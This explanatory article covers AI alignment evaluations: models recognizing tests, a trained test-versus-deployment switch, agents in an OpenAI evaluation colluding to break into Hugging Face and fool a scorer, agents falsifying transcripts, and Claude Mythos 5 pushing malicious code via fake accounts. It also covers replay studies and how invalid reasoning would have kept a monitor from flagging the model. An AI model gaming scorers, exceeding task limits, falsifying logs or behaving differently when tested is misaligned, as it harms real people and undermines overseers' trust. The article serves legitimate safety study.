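Developers can make tests harder to recognize, up to a point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated workplace for coding agents and used it to run real tasks from its staff's work. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Anthropic models, since superseded, couldn't reliably tell these runs from the original records. But when researchers asked the models to distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work, they could still do so reliably. The remaining clue was the task itself, since testing whether a model would sabotage safety research requires giving it an opportunity to do so.

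Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to output the label "REFUSE" when its prompt announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when it announced deployment. On new questions with the same announcements, the model gave the correct label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, it was correct in only 459 of 2,880 cases and usually gave no valid label. It had apparently learned particular wordings instead of the idea of a test, so a tester who rephrased the prompt would soon have noticed the odd outputs.

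Santos-Grueiro argues that this experiment undermines the hope that training's preference for simple policies would rule out such switches. The experiment shows that a network can easily learn a switch when someone trains it to, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training would produce one. Santos-Grueiro explicitly does not claim that testing is useless or that good behavior is a sign of deception, and recommends examining a model's internal activations, which might differ even where its outputs match.

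### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face want?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent's task was to obtain a secret string, or flag, from a target program by exploiting a specified weakness. By the benchmark's estimate, 30 to 40 percent of these tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

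METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The comparison of motives covered the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and tagged every apparent reason for joining, so one agent could have several tags.

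| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also tagged each agent with a main motive. The motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent of agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 percent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate and that nobody had time to check the tags in detail.

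The tags are also weak evidence about why the agents joined, because all 100 joined. An interest in the scorer explains joining only if the agents that stayed out were less interested. Few such agents were available for comparison, since more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

Better evidence is that many of the agents already had a way to produce the correct flag but held back from using it. If they had wanted only the answer, they could have submitted it and stopped. They held back because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the flag alone would have earned full marks. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would not have understood why they went to so much trouble for a passing score they could already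 get. Their written reasoning shows the false belief, which explains the actions as attempts to pass.

The evidence that the agents wanted to help one another is more ambiguous. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which seems to contradict an objective of passing their own tasks. But several thought they had already ruined their chances of passing. One that still had a very large budget wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to the sacrifice. Another canceled part of an experiment because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. The agents may have cared about the group, but they believed they had little to lose by many of their sacrifices.

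These agents knew they would be scored, and knowing this made their behavior worse. They often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found many plans to fool the automated scorer, but only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to avoid detection by people. This differs from deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during the evaluation and saves its misconduct for later.

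#### Can investigators trust the transcripts?

Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent. Every case that METR found was a small, obvious trial. But its scan missed several known cases, and more skillful falsification would have been harder to find, so the investigators can't rule it out.

The agents didn't seem to try to falsify their written reasoning, even though a scorer with full access would have seen that too. The investigators aren't sure why. It may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, so the agents never learned to adjust it for whoever might read it. If so, the reasoning is probably more candid than that of a model whose developers rewarded reasoning that looked good.

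The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although about 5 percent of the attackers had been GPT-5.6 Sol. It often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

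The researchers could not run the most informative experiments because OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the attackers. With access to that model, they could have told some agents how the scorer really worked, given others a task that was possible, and counted how many still joined the attack.

### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

AISI ran experiments of this kind on an incident from its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and its *Incident Report* counts ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 by Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and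 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. The model might have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person, or it might have attacked anyway and the talk of personas was an excuse.

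*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

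After about four of the added facts, the model became more likely than not to answer that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

A direct prohibition in the model's notes changed its behavior far more than evidence that it would hurt someone. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it could change course at that point. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

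These results are strong evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook real people for characters. If that were the reason, attacks should become less frequent as evidence that the people are real accumulates. The explanation could still hold if the model didn't believe the added facts. In the replay, that disbelief would have been correct, because everything there was simulated. The model's answers to direct questions suggest that it did believe them, but a model may not rely on the same beliefs when answering a question as when working on a task.

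Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's justifications and listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably also have produced some errors that favored a real maintainer.

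They regard this as support for "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that lets it continue. But the same lopsided errors could come from a strong expectation of being in a simulation, which a model might easily acquire if much of its training took place in simulations. The unchanged attack rate is better evidence because it shows that the attack didn't depend on the conclusion.

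#### Better behavior, or better recognition of tests?

The researchers ran the same replay on six other models. Five of them (Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

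The remaining model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. That could be a real improvement, but Opus 5.5 also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its alignment. Newer Anthropic models made such remarks more often, and models that made them generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize the evaluation.

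Two beliefs about being in a test can have opposite effects. A model has an excuse to attack the people around it if it thinks they are simulated, but a reason not to if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. Counting every mention of a test together would hide both effects. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation so often that they couldn't interpret its behavior.

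### How much is each kind of evidence worth?

Bad behavior in a test is usually better evidence than good behavior. A deceptively aligned system would behave well in a test, so good behavior doesn't count against deceptive alignment. An attack, however, shows that the system will attack in at least some circumstances. Bad behavior is weaker evidence if the model's output includes a remark that everything is simulated, but it still counts. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously despite such remarks, partly because some models also produce them in real use.

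Written reasoning is most useful for learning what a system believed, which actions alone rarely reveal. Without it, nobody would have known why the agents in the OpenAI evaluation were so interested in a scorer they could already have satisfied. Reasoning is most convincing when it makes the system look bad. An agent that writes that an attack is out of scope, and then joins it, is probably not writing to impress a reader. An excuse is weaker evidence, because an honestly mistaken system and a rationalizing one could both write it. Excuses can also mislead automated monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

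A model that never mentions a test may still have recognized one. Similarly, 43 to 89 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained no explicit reasoning about harm. In those runs, the model may not have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing anything down.

Altered replays are the best of the three for choosing between specific explanations, because the researcher changes a fact and sees whether the behavior changes with it. "It thought the people were simulated" was a plausible reading of a transcript, but when researchers tested it with altered replays, its prediction failed. Altered replays require access to the model, which the investigators at OpenAI didn't have, and they work only if the model treats the replay as it treated the original.

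Replays could also help show why Opus 5.5 behaved better. Researchers could run it through a series of replays, each with fewer signs of an alignment test. If attacks reappeared as researchers removed these signs, recognition of the test would explain at least part of the improvement. If attacks never reappeared, better training would become a more likely explanation. But the model might still be recognizing the test from the opportunity to attack someone, the one sign that no replay of this incident can remove.
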